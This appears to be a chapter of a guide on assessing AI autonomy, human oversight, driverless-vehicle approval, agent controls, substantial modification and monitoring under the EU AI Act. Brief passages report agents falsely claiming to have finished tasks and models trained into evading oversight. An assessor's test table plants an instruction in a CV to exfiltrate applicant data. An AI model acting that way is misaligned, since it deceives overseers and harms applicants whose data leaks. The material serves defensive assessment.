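If council staff stop checking a system's answers, the system becomes more autonomous even if its software hasn't changed. An assessor therefore cannot judge autonomy from the design alone. Autonomy depends on what the system is allowed to do, how long it may run before a person checks it, whose authority it uses, and who could step in before harm occurs. The three invented systems below could use much of the same technology and still differ on all four points.

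| | Housing-benefit system | Driverless taxi | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may do | Recommend approval or refusal | Steer, brake and change lanes | Rank applicants, book interviews, send rejections |
| For how long | One claim | A whole trip | A batch of several hundred applications |
| With what authority | None until a caseworker signs | A permit for certain roads | The recruiter's email and calendar accounts |
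| Who can intervene in time | The caseworker | Often nobody, so the car must stop itself | The recruiter, but only if the agent waits |

Small settings can change these answers. If the benefit system's refusals take effect after 48 hours unless a caseworker objects, the system decides alone whenever caseworkers are too busy to review them in time.

### When human review helps

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. When a system identifies someone by remote biometrics, two people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, as Nannini and colleagues point out, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, so the Act does not always require a person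 to approve each decision.

Reviewers are part of the system and also make mistakes. Suppose the benefit system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. Caseworkers review every decision and correct 60% of the errors, which leaves 20. But they also wrongly change 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 28.5 errors on average. The total is then 48.5 errors, so reviewing all 1,000 decisions lowers the error rate only from 5% to 4.85%.

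If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of correct outputs they spoil, then

> final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces errors only if *f* is below *ec*/(1 − *e*), which here is about 3.2%. That limit falls as the system improves. If the provider cuts the system's error rate to 1% and the caseworkers review cases as before, the final error rate is about 3.4%, more than three times the rate without review.

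The office should not scrap the review on these figures alone, because some errors may be more serious than others. The 30 errors that caseworkers corrected might be refusals that would have caused families to lose their homes, and the 28.5 they introduced might be small overpayments. An assessor should count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately before deciding whether the review is worth keeping.

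### How readily people follow wrong advice

*Automation bias*, which Article 14 mentions by name, is people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong, and very experienced readers' share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Part of each drop probably reflects help from good suggestions, so the drops overstate the harm done by bad ones. But the most experienced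 readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, so a 60% catch rate looks optimistic for such work.

Other groups are better at resisting incorrect AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed it in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9%. The cadets did no better with correct advice, which they remained reluctant to follow. In terms of the formula, training may raise *c* without lowering *f*.

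Researchers disagree about how common automation bias is among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers who had no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their real job. The survey plausibly suggests that people check poorly when they have no reason to be careful. But the radiologists were experts reading the kind of image they read at work, so an assessor cannot assume that expertise prevents the bias.

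The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. If caseworkers can approve a refusal with one click but must fill in a form to change it, the form will reduce the number of wrong refusals they correct.

### Testing reviewers along with the system

To measure both rates, a provider can hide known errors in ordinary work and have reviewers check it at their normal speed. It should compare the results with those of the system alone and of people working alone, since the combination may perform worse than either.

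The hidden errors should be about as rare as real ones. Three in ten of the suggestions given to the radiologists were wrong, and people who find faults less often probably look less hard. But a realistic test needs many cases. If 5% of claims contain an error, the provider needs 2,000 claims to include 100 errors. Suppose caseworkers catch 60 of these and wrongly change 57 (3%) of the 1,900 correct decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the share they wrongly change runs from about 2.3% to 3.9%. At the bottom of that range, review corrects more decisions than it spoils, and at the top it spoils more than it corrects, so even a test this long would not show whether the office is better off with review.

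One test at launch is not enough, because the way people use a system can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later returned to their old habits. Caseworkers may instead start approving everything, so the office should keep planting known errors in their work after launch to check whether they catch them.

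According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, reviewers catch more errors if they decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Explanations are less dependable because they can make people rely on the system more, and they reduce over-reliance only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. For a benefit claim, showing the payslip next to the income figure would therefore probably help reviewers more than a paragraph of reasoning.

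A second reviewer may help less than the two reviewers' separate scores suggest. If each catches 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. But a reviewer who can see the first one's signature is not independent, and each may expect the other to do the careful reading. The test should therefore measure how many errors the pair catches together, rather than calculate it from their separate scores.

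The employer's rules can undermine a good design. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and ensuring that productivity targets don't harm the careers of those who override it. An assessor can check this from the office's records. If a file takes six minutes to read and staff have 90 seconds, they can't review it properly. The assessor can also ask what happens to a caseworker who overrides the system twice as often as colleagues do.

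The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In 2026, the European Union replaced a broader duty to ensure that all staff understand AI with a weaker duty to take measures that support this understanding. Providers can help by stating in the instructions how long a proper review takes. Nannini and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Fink, call a reviewer without enough time or authority a "liability sponge", because they take the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

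### How regulators approve driverless vehicles

A driverless car can hit a pedestrian before a remote operator has understood what is happening. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules, therefore does not rely on the operator to get the car out of danger. The operator may tell the car to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary, but may not drive it.

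The maker first declares the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself. These cover rain and snow, light, fog, road markings, type of road and, where relevant, the area. The vehicle must detect these limits and predict when it is about to cross one. At the limit, it performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, in which it slows down, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and stops in the safest place it can. It may set off again only after an operator or its own checks confirm that the cause has gone. The vehicle has to enforce its limits itself, unlike a hiring tool, whose users can ignore the intended purpose stated in its manual.

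The approval authority also examines the maker's *safety management system*, the procedures for finding hazards, controlling suppliers and responding to problems throughout the vehicle's life.

The next step is the safety case, in which the maker argues that the vehicle poses no *unreasonable risk*. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. The maker sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account any available data on accidents and on the performance of competent, careful drivers.

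Evidence for the safety case comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The maker must show that its simulator is credible, and the authority checks this. Under the new global rules, authorities may demand more tests, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

After approval, the maker must collect and report data on how the vehicles perform. The car records collisions, emergency manoeuvres, requests to the operator and the software version that was running, so investigators can tie an accident to the version that caused it.

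The tests become much more specific when the permitted conditions are narrow. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) introduced detailed requirements for cars that park themselves. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h. The car must stop in front of the smallest person or object it is supposed to detect, which testers place behind a bend or at the top of a ramp. Testers also override the system from inside and outside the vehicle. The authority sets the pass marks and can add scenarios.

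### Where the driving rules stand

Since 2022, the EU has allowed fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and for valet parking, with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. In June 2026, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) allowed unlimited production of vehicles for automated valet parking. Driverless taxis and shuttles are still subject to the limit.

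In June 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted global requirements for self-driving cars under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 treaty accept each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which does not provide for this, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The version under the 1958 treaty, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the parties object. Sidley thinks the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, will almost certainly not copy the text into its law.

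The global rules require a vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports, but they set no numerical limit on crashes. They rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach suits vehicles with very different designs and gives makers less reason to tune a car to a known test. But two authorities can reach different verdicts on the same safety case. Because countries in the 1958 treaty accept each other's approvals, a maker could apply to the more lenient authority and sell in the other countries.

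According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the experts who drafted the rules submitted guidance in November 2026 that should help authorities apply them consistently. In October, the European Commission had proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Human drivers do not pose this risk because they do not all make the same mistake at the same time.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company that gains authorisation for a self-driving vehicle is responsible for how it drives. Someone in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid request. Like a human reviewer, this person may stop paying attention, so assessors need to test how quickly someone who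 has been reading a book can regain control. The government planned to allow pilot driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

### Why mileage alone is slow to prove safety

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance without a death is

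> 3.0 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than the human one.

The number of private robotaxis in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by CTV News. If each drove 40,000 miles a year, an assumption for illustration, they would cover 320 million miles a year. But they belong to different companies and run different software, so one company's safe miles are weak evidence that another's cars are safe. The American operator Waymo reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. Its fleet has grown since, so its total may now be near or above 275 million miles.

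Reaching that distance would not settle whether the cars are safe enough. The calculation assumes no deaths, including those caused by other people, because the US rate counts those too. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. The US rate also covers drunk drivers and country roads at night, so it is a poor comparison for taxis that work mostly in cities. Careful, competent drivers do better than average, and if their rate were half the national one, a test against it would require 550 million miles without a death. The miles also accumulate across many software versions, each of which may drive differently.

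Rates of less severe events can be tested sooner because these events are more common. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough for the same test. A company can therefore learn quite early whether its cars injure fewer people. Concluding that they also kill fewer people requires a further assumption, because fatal crashes may have different causes.

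Regulators ask for a safety case because mileage cannot be the main evidence for a car's first approval. The car would have to drive that many miles before it was approved.

### Assessing software agents

Software agents act through other programs, such as email or payment services. The AI Act does not define these agents, and according to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published no guidance specific to them by April 2026.

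Their paper sorts agents into nine common types and shows that the duties depend on where an agent works, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects. The recruitment agent is high-risk because it screens and ranks applicants. An agent built the same way but used to summarise meetings need only meet transparency duties. One that repairs a power company's computers may count as critical infrastructure, and one that suggests diagnoses may be a medical device. If an agent delegates work to three others, its provider must also decide whether to assess one system or four, which depends on whether the provider sells the helpers separately.

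Errors accumulate over a long task. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 steps succeed is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, the agent would need to succeed on 99.99% of its steps. This calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes, and too optimistic for one whose early mistake makes every later step worse. A provider should therefore measure success on complete tasks and use single-step success rates to find weak points.

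The provider cannot test every route through a task. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent with *k* tools and *n* steps has up to *kⁿ* possible sequences, so ten tools and six steps give up to a million, even without varying the emails or files the agent reads. As with the emergency-call software, the provider needs both random tests and a deliberate search for severe failures.

Both kinds of test need a copy of the employer's systems, with an applicant database, a calendar and a mail server that delivers nothing to real people. Testers should score each task by inspecting the state of these systems at the end, because the agent's own report may be wrong. In a study that Nannini and colleagues cite, agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the systems showed that they had not. Assessors have few existing examples to follow. Fewer than 10% of the developers behind 30 agents in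 a 2025 index reported any outside safety evaluation.

### Whether an intended purpose can bound an agent

It is hard to state an intended purpose for an assistant that will attempt whatever its user asks. Nannini and colleagues write that the provider can either exclude high-risk uses, by contract and by technical restrictions, or design for the strictest rules that a foreseeable use would trigger. They warn that a general disclaimer is not enough if customers can easily connect the assistant to a hiring system.

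A driverless car's operating conditions are a useful model for setting limits on the recruitment agent. Its provider could specify which databases the agent may open, whom it may email, how many messages it may send in an hour and what it does when a request falls outside these limits. An assessor can test each of these restrictions, but not a description as vague as "supports recruitment".

Technical limits cannot always keep a system to its intended purpose, because the same action can serve a harmless purpose or a regulated one. A provider can block a general assistant from opening an applicant database, but a manager can still paste ten CVs into the chat and ask for a ranking. To prevent this, the provider would have to detect the request itself, and its detector will sometimes fail. An intended purpose therefore limits the uses of a specialised agent with a fixed set of tools fairly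 well, but those of a general assistant only loosely.

An agent that finds and connects to new tools while it works is even harder to assess. The list of tools assessed may be out of date within a week, and the provider has no contract with the companies that supply the new ones. For high-risk uses, it is prudent to limit the agent to a fixed list and assess any addition before the agent can use it.

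### Permissions, logs and the stop button

A model told not to delete files may still delete them, because it misreads the instruction or obeys a contrary one hidden in a document. Nannini and colleagues add that training can teach a model to evade oversight if evasion earned it a better score. They conclude that limits must be enforced outside the model, in the software that connects it to other systems. For instance, an agent that only summarises email should have credentials that let it read the inbox but not send or delete messages.

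An assessor can check such limits without looking inside the model. For the recruitment agent, the tests might include these:

| Control | What the assessor does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Signs in as a recruiter who cannot see pay records and asks the agent for them | The agent supplies the records |
| Permissions | Hides an instruction in a CV to email the list of applicants to an outside address | The mail server accepts the message |
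| Logging | Picks 20 rejections and reconstructs how each came about | A step is missing, or the log disagrees with the mail server |
| Stopping | Presses stop halfway through a batch of 200 emails | Messages continue to leave, or nobody can tell who received one |

The log should record which tool the agent used, what data it retrieved, what happened as a result, and whether a person or the agent started the action. It will contain a lot of personal information about applicants, so the provider has to balance keeping a complete record against complying with data protection law.

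A stop button helps only if a person can press it before the agent does much harm. If the agent sends five emails a second and a recruiter takes eight seconds to notice a mistake and react, it will have sent 40 by the time the recruiter stops it. A limit of one email every ten seconds would reduce that to one at most. Stopping can also leave work half done, for example when the agent has cancelled an interview but not yet booked its replacement. A car's standard safe state is to stand still with its warning lights on, but an agent needs a safe state for each kind of task. The assessor should interrupt the agent at awkward moments to see whether it reaches one.

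An agent should wait for approval before taking an action that nobody can undo, because checking afterwards may be too late. But a recruiter who must approve 200 emails one by one will soon approve them by habit. Nannini and colleagues suggest adjusting the level of approval to the risk of each action, and pausing only the steps that depend on the reviewer's answer. This should leave the recruiter with fewer decisions and more time for each.

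Spain's data protection authority offered a simpler rule in February 2026. Under it, an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the power to take actions that affect people. The recruitment agent has all three, since it reads CVs from strangers, holds personal files and sends rejections. Its provider could remove the third by having the agent draft rejections for a recruiter to send. The provider would then have to test how many wrong rejections the recruiter catches.

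## Deciding when a change requires a new assessment

Every test result in a technical file comes from one combination of model, prompt, settings and surrounding software. If a provider removes a recruitment agent's ability to send emails, for example, the old results may no longer apply. A certificate therefore covers only a specific version, or a range of versions that the assessor has considered, even if the provider later sells other versions under the same name.

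Most of the examples below come from CERRE.

| What changes | Example | What may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor of a hiring tool replaces the language model inside it | Any of the test results |
| Data | The employer retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications | Error rates for particular groups |
| Prompt | A benefits system gets an instruction to answer in two sentences | The accuracy of answers that need exceptions |
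| Threshold | The employer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | The balance between the two kinds of error |
| Use | The employer ranks its own staff for promotion | Everything measured on outside applicants |
| Surrounding software | A program that supplies risk scores to another program changes | The second program's alarm limits |

The hardest case is a change to one system that affects how safely another works. Suppose a hospital uses one program to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them afterwards, with looser alarm limits for patients the first program rates as low-risk. The maker of the first program recalibrates it on recent patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The second program now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on, and it may miss a patient who is getting worse. Neither maker has clearly done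 anything that requires a new assessment, yet the risk to patients has changed.

### The legal test

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), the duty applies even if the modified system stays with its current user.

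The phrase "affects compliance" is hard to interpret. Suppose an update might change how many melanomas the mole tool finds, but a new test shows that the tool still meets its limit. The definition seems to require an actual effect on compliance, so the provider could argue that the update is not a substantial change. The European Commission's *Recital 128* is broader and covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The article takes precedence over the recital, but the provider needs evidence under either reading, because it cannot know that an update is harmless without checking. The provider also makes the first judgement and pays for any new assessment, so it has a reason to find that its updates are minor.

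The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product law, lets a manufacturer reuse tests and documents in a new assessment for aspects that the modification does not change. It also classes software updates and repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

A series of minor updates can add up to a substantial change, so CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider checking for this periodically, though it notes the extra cost. It also points out that trying an update on some live users may count as deployment, not research. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

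### Changes settled in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in the first one. The AI Act has a specific rule for systems that keep learning after release, such as a fraud filter that adjusts itself every night. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical file.

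That rule does not mention a frozen model that engineers retrain once a year. But the general definition covers this case because it excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the description needs. "The filter will improve with use" covers almost any change and gives an assessor nothing to test. A useful plan would name the data the filter may learn from, cap its error rate on a fixed set of transactions, and require the previous version to be restored if the filter exceeds the cap. The assessor could then test the cap and the restoration without knowing what the filter will learn.

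Providers also have to decide how much to include in the plan. Including more makes the first assessment longer and more expensive, but makes later assessments less likely.

### When is a changed system still the same system?

These rules assume that someone can tell whether an updated system is still the one the assessor examined. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats this as a case of an old philosophical problem about artefacts, which can survive the replacement of their parts. On Ferrario's account, an AI system remains the same as long as it keeps:

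- its function, meaning what its makers designed it to do
- its *trustworthiness profile*, the commitments it must meet to count as working properly, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability
- its *trustworthiness level*, an overall score for how well it meets them

Ferrario argues that the AI Act already follows much of this account. The first assessment fixes the purpose and the commitments, monitoring checks that the system still meets them, and a substantial modification legally makes it a new system. But the Act lacks the overall score. Ferrario would divide the score into bands, so that small fluctuations don't matter but a move into another band prompts a decision about whether to reassess.

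Ferrario's test case is a hospital tool that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease fills the department with older patients, who differ from those in the tool's training data. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, but doctors notice that the tool now gives the same explanations for different patients. The provider insists that the tool is the same, but many doctors disagree.

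On Ferrario's criteria the doctors are right, unless the provider settled these changes in advance and the overall score held up. The function is the same, but the new fairness constraints and explanations alter the profile. The legal test probably gives the same result. The purpose has not changed, but the constraints can change who gets priority, and explanations that no longer distinguish between patients make it harder for doctors to oversee the tool. Stable accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whether a new assessment is needed.

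The overall score is the weakest part of the proposal. Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one respect may be tolerable if the others remain high, so a tool could become less accurate for older patients but stay in its band because better explanations offset the loss in its score. The Act's requirements apply separately, and a clear explanation does not make up for poor accuracy. Providers also choose the weights, which Ferrario wants them to declare and justify. The score could serve as an extra warning, but each commitment needs its own minimum.

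### The American change plan

The most developed scheme for approving changes in advance is the *predetermined change control plan* of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices. Congress gave the agency explicit power to accept such plans in 2022. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is the August 2025 version of a text that first became final in December 2024. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

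- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The manufacturer will probably need new authorisation to revise the plan itself, according to guidance from an international forum of device regulators. Al-Faruque (2026) reported on the guidance in August in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

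*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to reach the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original, on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. It also had to be *non-inferior* to the previous version in each subgroup, meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin.

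Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for only 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices. If both counts were right and covered the same kinds of device, only 15 of the 626 devices from 2023 and 2025, or 2.4%, would have had a plan. The two studies therefore probably selected or counted devices differently.

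*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. They suspect barriers that nobody has identified. Another explanation is that many manufacturers do not intend to change their models much, since they generally lock them after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*. The public records are also incomplete. Only 72% of the plans had public records of all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users.

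Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) make a more basic criticism in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can anticipate, which excludes open-ended learning, and how much freedom it gives depends on what the regulator will accept. They add that the cost of reassessment in Europe often leads manufacturers to sell static models, which become less accurate as patients and medical practice change. One author works for the device maker Philips, which would benefit from lighter rules, but the point about anticipation follows from how the plans work. Any form of advance approval has the same limit, because an assessor cannot approve a change that nobody can describe.

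In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding such plans to EU medical device law, and negotiations were still under way in August 2026. Until legislators agree, makers of medical AI must apply two tests to each update, because the AI Act's idea of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in medical device law.

### Four changes to a diagnostic tool

The mole tool described earlier is for adults who see a family doctor. It must find at least 90% of melanomas and wrongly flag at most 15% of patients without melanoma. The four changes below are hypothetical, and each requires different evidence to decide whether the tool needs a new assessment.

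The provider first retrains the tool on a year of new photographs from the same cameras and the same kinds of patient. If the first assessment covered such retraining, the provider needs no new one, but it must show that it stayed within the plan. The deciding evidence is whether the tool meets the original limits, overall and for each group, when tested on patients it has never seen. The provider should compare each new version with the one the notified body examined, as well as with the previous version. Otherwise, if every update may lose 1.5 percentage points, the share of melanomas found can fall from 95% to 89% in four updates, each of which passes.

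Next, the provider wants to offer the tool for 16-year-olds. The written intended purpose limits the tool to adults, so the provider needs a new assessment however well the tool performs. That assessment will need enough melanomas in teenagers, which are rare. The provider can reuse results that do not depend on age, such as the test that the tool rejects photographs from unlisted cameras. The answer is less clear when an expansion stays within the stated purpose. If the provider starts selling in a country where many more adults have dark skin, the purpose may not change, but the need for a new assessment depends on whether the original test data included enough patients with dark skin.

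In the third change, another company replaces the image model that the tool relies on. The provider should run the old and new versions on the same photographs and examine the cases in which they disagree. Suppose each finds 380 of 400 melanomas, but the new version misses 12 that the old one found and finds 12 that the old one missed. The detection rate is unchanged, but if ten of the new misses are on dark skin, the tool may have become worse for those patients. A clause that merely allows "supplier updates" should not count as foreseeing this change. Unless the plan specified what kind of replacement was acceptable and how to test it, the provider should treat the new model as a substantial modification.

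The last change is a security patch. The best evidence comes from comparing outputs before and after it. If the model is frozen and gives identical answers on several thousand varied photographs, the patch has very probably not changed its medical performance and counts as maintenance. The provider should also confirm that the attack no longer works. But a patch to the software that opens image files could alter the pixels slightly and reverse some borderline answers, in which case the provider has to repeat the accuracy test. Delaying a patch is also a problem because the Act requires cybersecurity, so a sensible plan would include a quick procedure for urgent patches.

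### Systems already on the market

The high-risk rules do not apply to most systems that were on the market before the rules take effect, in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products. Article 111(2), which the European Parliament and Council amended in 2026, brings such a system under the rules only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. As described earlier, Recital 39 of the amending regulation says that if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later copies of the same type and model are also exempt. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

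The exemption has no end date for private customers, so a company could sell one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and the same design to thousands of employers through the 2030s without ever assessing it under the Act. This encourages companies to rush releases. It also discourages repairs, because a provider that discovers bias may lose the exemption if fixing it requires a significant design change.

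The wording is also open to dispute. Recital 39 refers only to design, while recital 177 of the original Act also mentions changes of intended purpose and treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Recital 177 offers the better reading, since otherwise a provider could keep the exemption while selling an old tool for a new use. The regulation also does not define "type and model". Ferrario had already pointed out that the Act has no test for whether two systems on sale at the same time are the same system. Authorities will now need such a test whenever a provider claims that this year's product is the one it sold in 2027.

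The argument for the exemption is that it gives legal certainty to providers, who built these systems before the standards existed, and to customers, who have organised their work around them. A cut-off applied to each copy of the software would also look arbitrary, because a copy sold the day after the deadline would need an assessment while an identical one sold the day before would not. Assessing every existing system at once would worsen the shortage of notified bodies. Older systems remain subject to the Act's bans and to discrimination law.

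Many exemptions will be short, because software changes often and suppliers withdraw old models. The exemption will last longest for simple scoring programs that hardly change, and these can affect as many people as newer tools. Companies' need for certainty justifies a transition period but does not require a permanent exemption. The legislators gave public authorities a fixed date for compliance, and a later date for private users would let companies plan just as well.

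## Monitoring after release and reporting incidents

A system's error rate can rise even if its provider changes nothing, for example because benefit rules change, different people apply or users switch to a new phone camera. A system that performs exactly as it did in testing may also have faults that the tests were too short to reveal. If the emergency-call software passes its test with a true failure rate of 1 in 5,000 and then handles a million life-threatening calls a year, it will fail on about 200 of them.

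Monitoring continues the assessment with more cases, all from real use. Their results can be compared with those of the earlier assessment, which is why Mökander and colleagues treat the two as complementary. The European Commission's *Recital 155* calls monitoring key to dealing with systems that keep learning after release, since no earlier test could have covered what they learn.

### What Article 72 requires

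The current text of the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime, so they cannot just wait for complaints. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must include interactions with other AI systems, as with the hospital program whose alarm limits depended on another program's risk scores. Deployers may supply the data, but the duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police. Monitoring may therefore be weakest for some of the systems that can lead to people losing their liberty.

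The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical file. Under the original Act, the Commission would have imposed a binding template. In 2026 the European Union replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could fit the plan to their own organisation. This helps firms with unusual products, but the guidance may arrive only three months before the duties for listed uses begin, and authorities will find it harder to compare plans that follow different designs. Financial institutions and makers of regulated products may add the required elements to monitoring plans they already have under other laws.

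Article 72 does not specify what to measure, how often, or which result should make the provider act. For a hypothetical system that decides benefit claims, the plan might settle these points as follows:

| Question | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| What does the provider measure? | Wrong refusals and wrong payments, overall and by group |
| How does it learn the right answer? | Senior caseworkers decide 1,000 random claims a month again, without seeing the system's answer |
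| Who reviews the figures? | A named manager who does not answer to the sales or development team |
| What triggers an investigation? | 34 errors in a month |
| What stops automatic refusals? | 45 errors in a month, or any refusal that leaves someone homeless |

### Learning what the right answer was

The second row is usually the hardest to fill in. Benefit claims are an easy case, because the rules determine the right answer and an experienced caseworker can find it. The sample of claims to check has to be random, because appeals reveal only the wrong refusals that claimants had the energy to contest, and claimants rarely appeal when they are paid too much.

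When the mole tool refers a patient, a biopsy soon shows whether they have melanoma. Patients with a "low suspicion" result don't get a biopsy, so a missed cancer may come to light a year later at another hospital. The provider could link its records to a cancer registry, or pay for a dermatologist to examine a random sample of these patients. An employer using a hiring tool never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. It can learn something by interviewing a few rejected applicants, but few employers will want to spend the time unless the provider asks them to.

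While waiting for outcomes, the provider can watch for *drift*, a change over time in the system's inputs or outputs. If the mole tool usually refers 11% of patients and the share rises to 16% in one month, something has changed, perhaps the patients or their cameras. This check is fast and inexpensive because it does not compare outputs with correct answers, but it cannot replace that comparison. New kinds of input do not always cause errors, and if the benefit rules change while the claims look the same, the error rate can rise without visible drift.

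### Setting an alarm

Suppose the benefit system had an error rate of 2% when the provider assessed it. A monthly sample of 1,000 claims should contain about 20 errors, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 4.4. Engineers often set an alarm three standard deviations above the expected number, here 34 errors. If the true rate stays at 2%, this alarm will sound by chance about once in 34 years.

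Suppose the true rate rises to 3%. The sample will contain about 30 errors, which is still below the alarm threshold, so the alarm sounds in only about a quarter of months. Detection takes four months on average, and more than six months about one time in six. If the system decides 50,000 claims a month, four months at the higher rate add 2,000 wrong decisions.

A lower alarm level shortens the wait but causes more false alarms:

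| Alarm level | False alarms if the rate is still 2% | Chance of an alarm each month at 3% | Average time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 errors | One in 34 years | 25% | 4 months |
| 30 errors | One in 4 years | 53% | 1.9 months |
| 28 errors | One in 20 months | 67% | 1.5 months |

For this system, 28 seems the better choice, because a needless investigation every 20 months is a small problem compared with wrongly refusing hundreds of families support each month.

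The provider can improve both figures by checking more claims. If it checked 4,000 a month and set the alarm at 107 errors, it would detect the rise in the first month about 90% of the time, with no more false alarms than in the first row. It can also add up the errors from several months. Monthly counts of 30, 31, 32 and 29 would not trigger an alarm set at 34, but they total 122, nearly five standard deviations above the expected 80.

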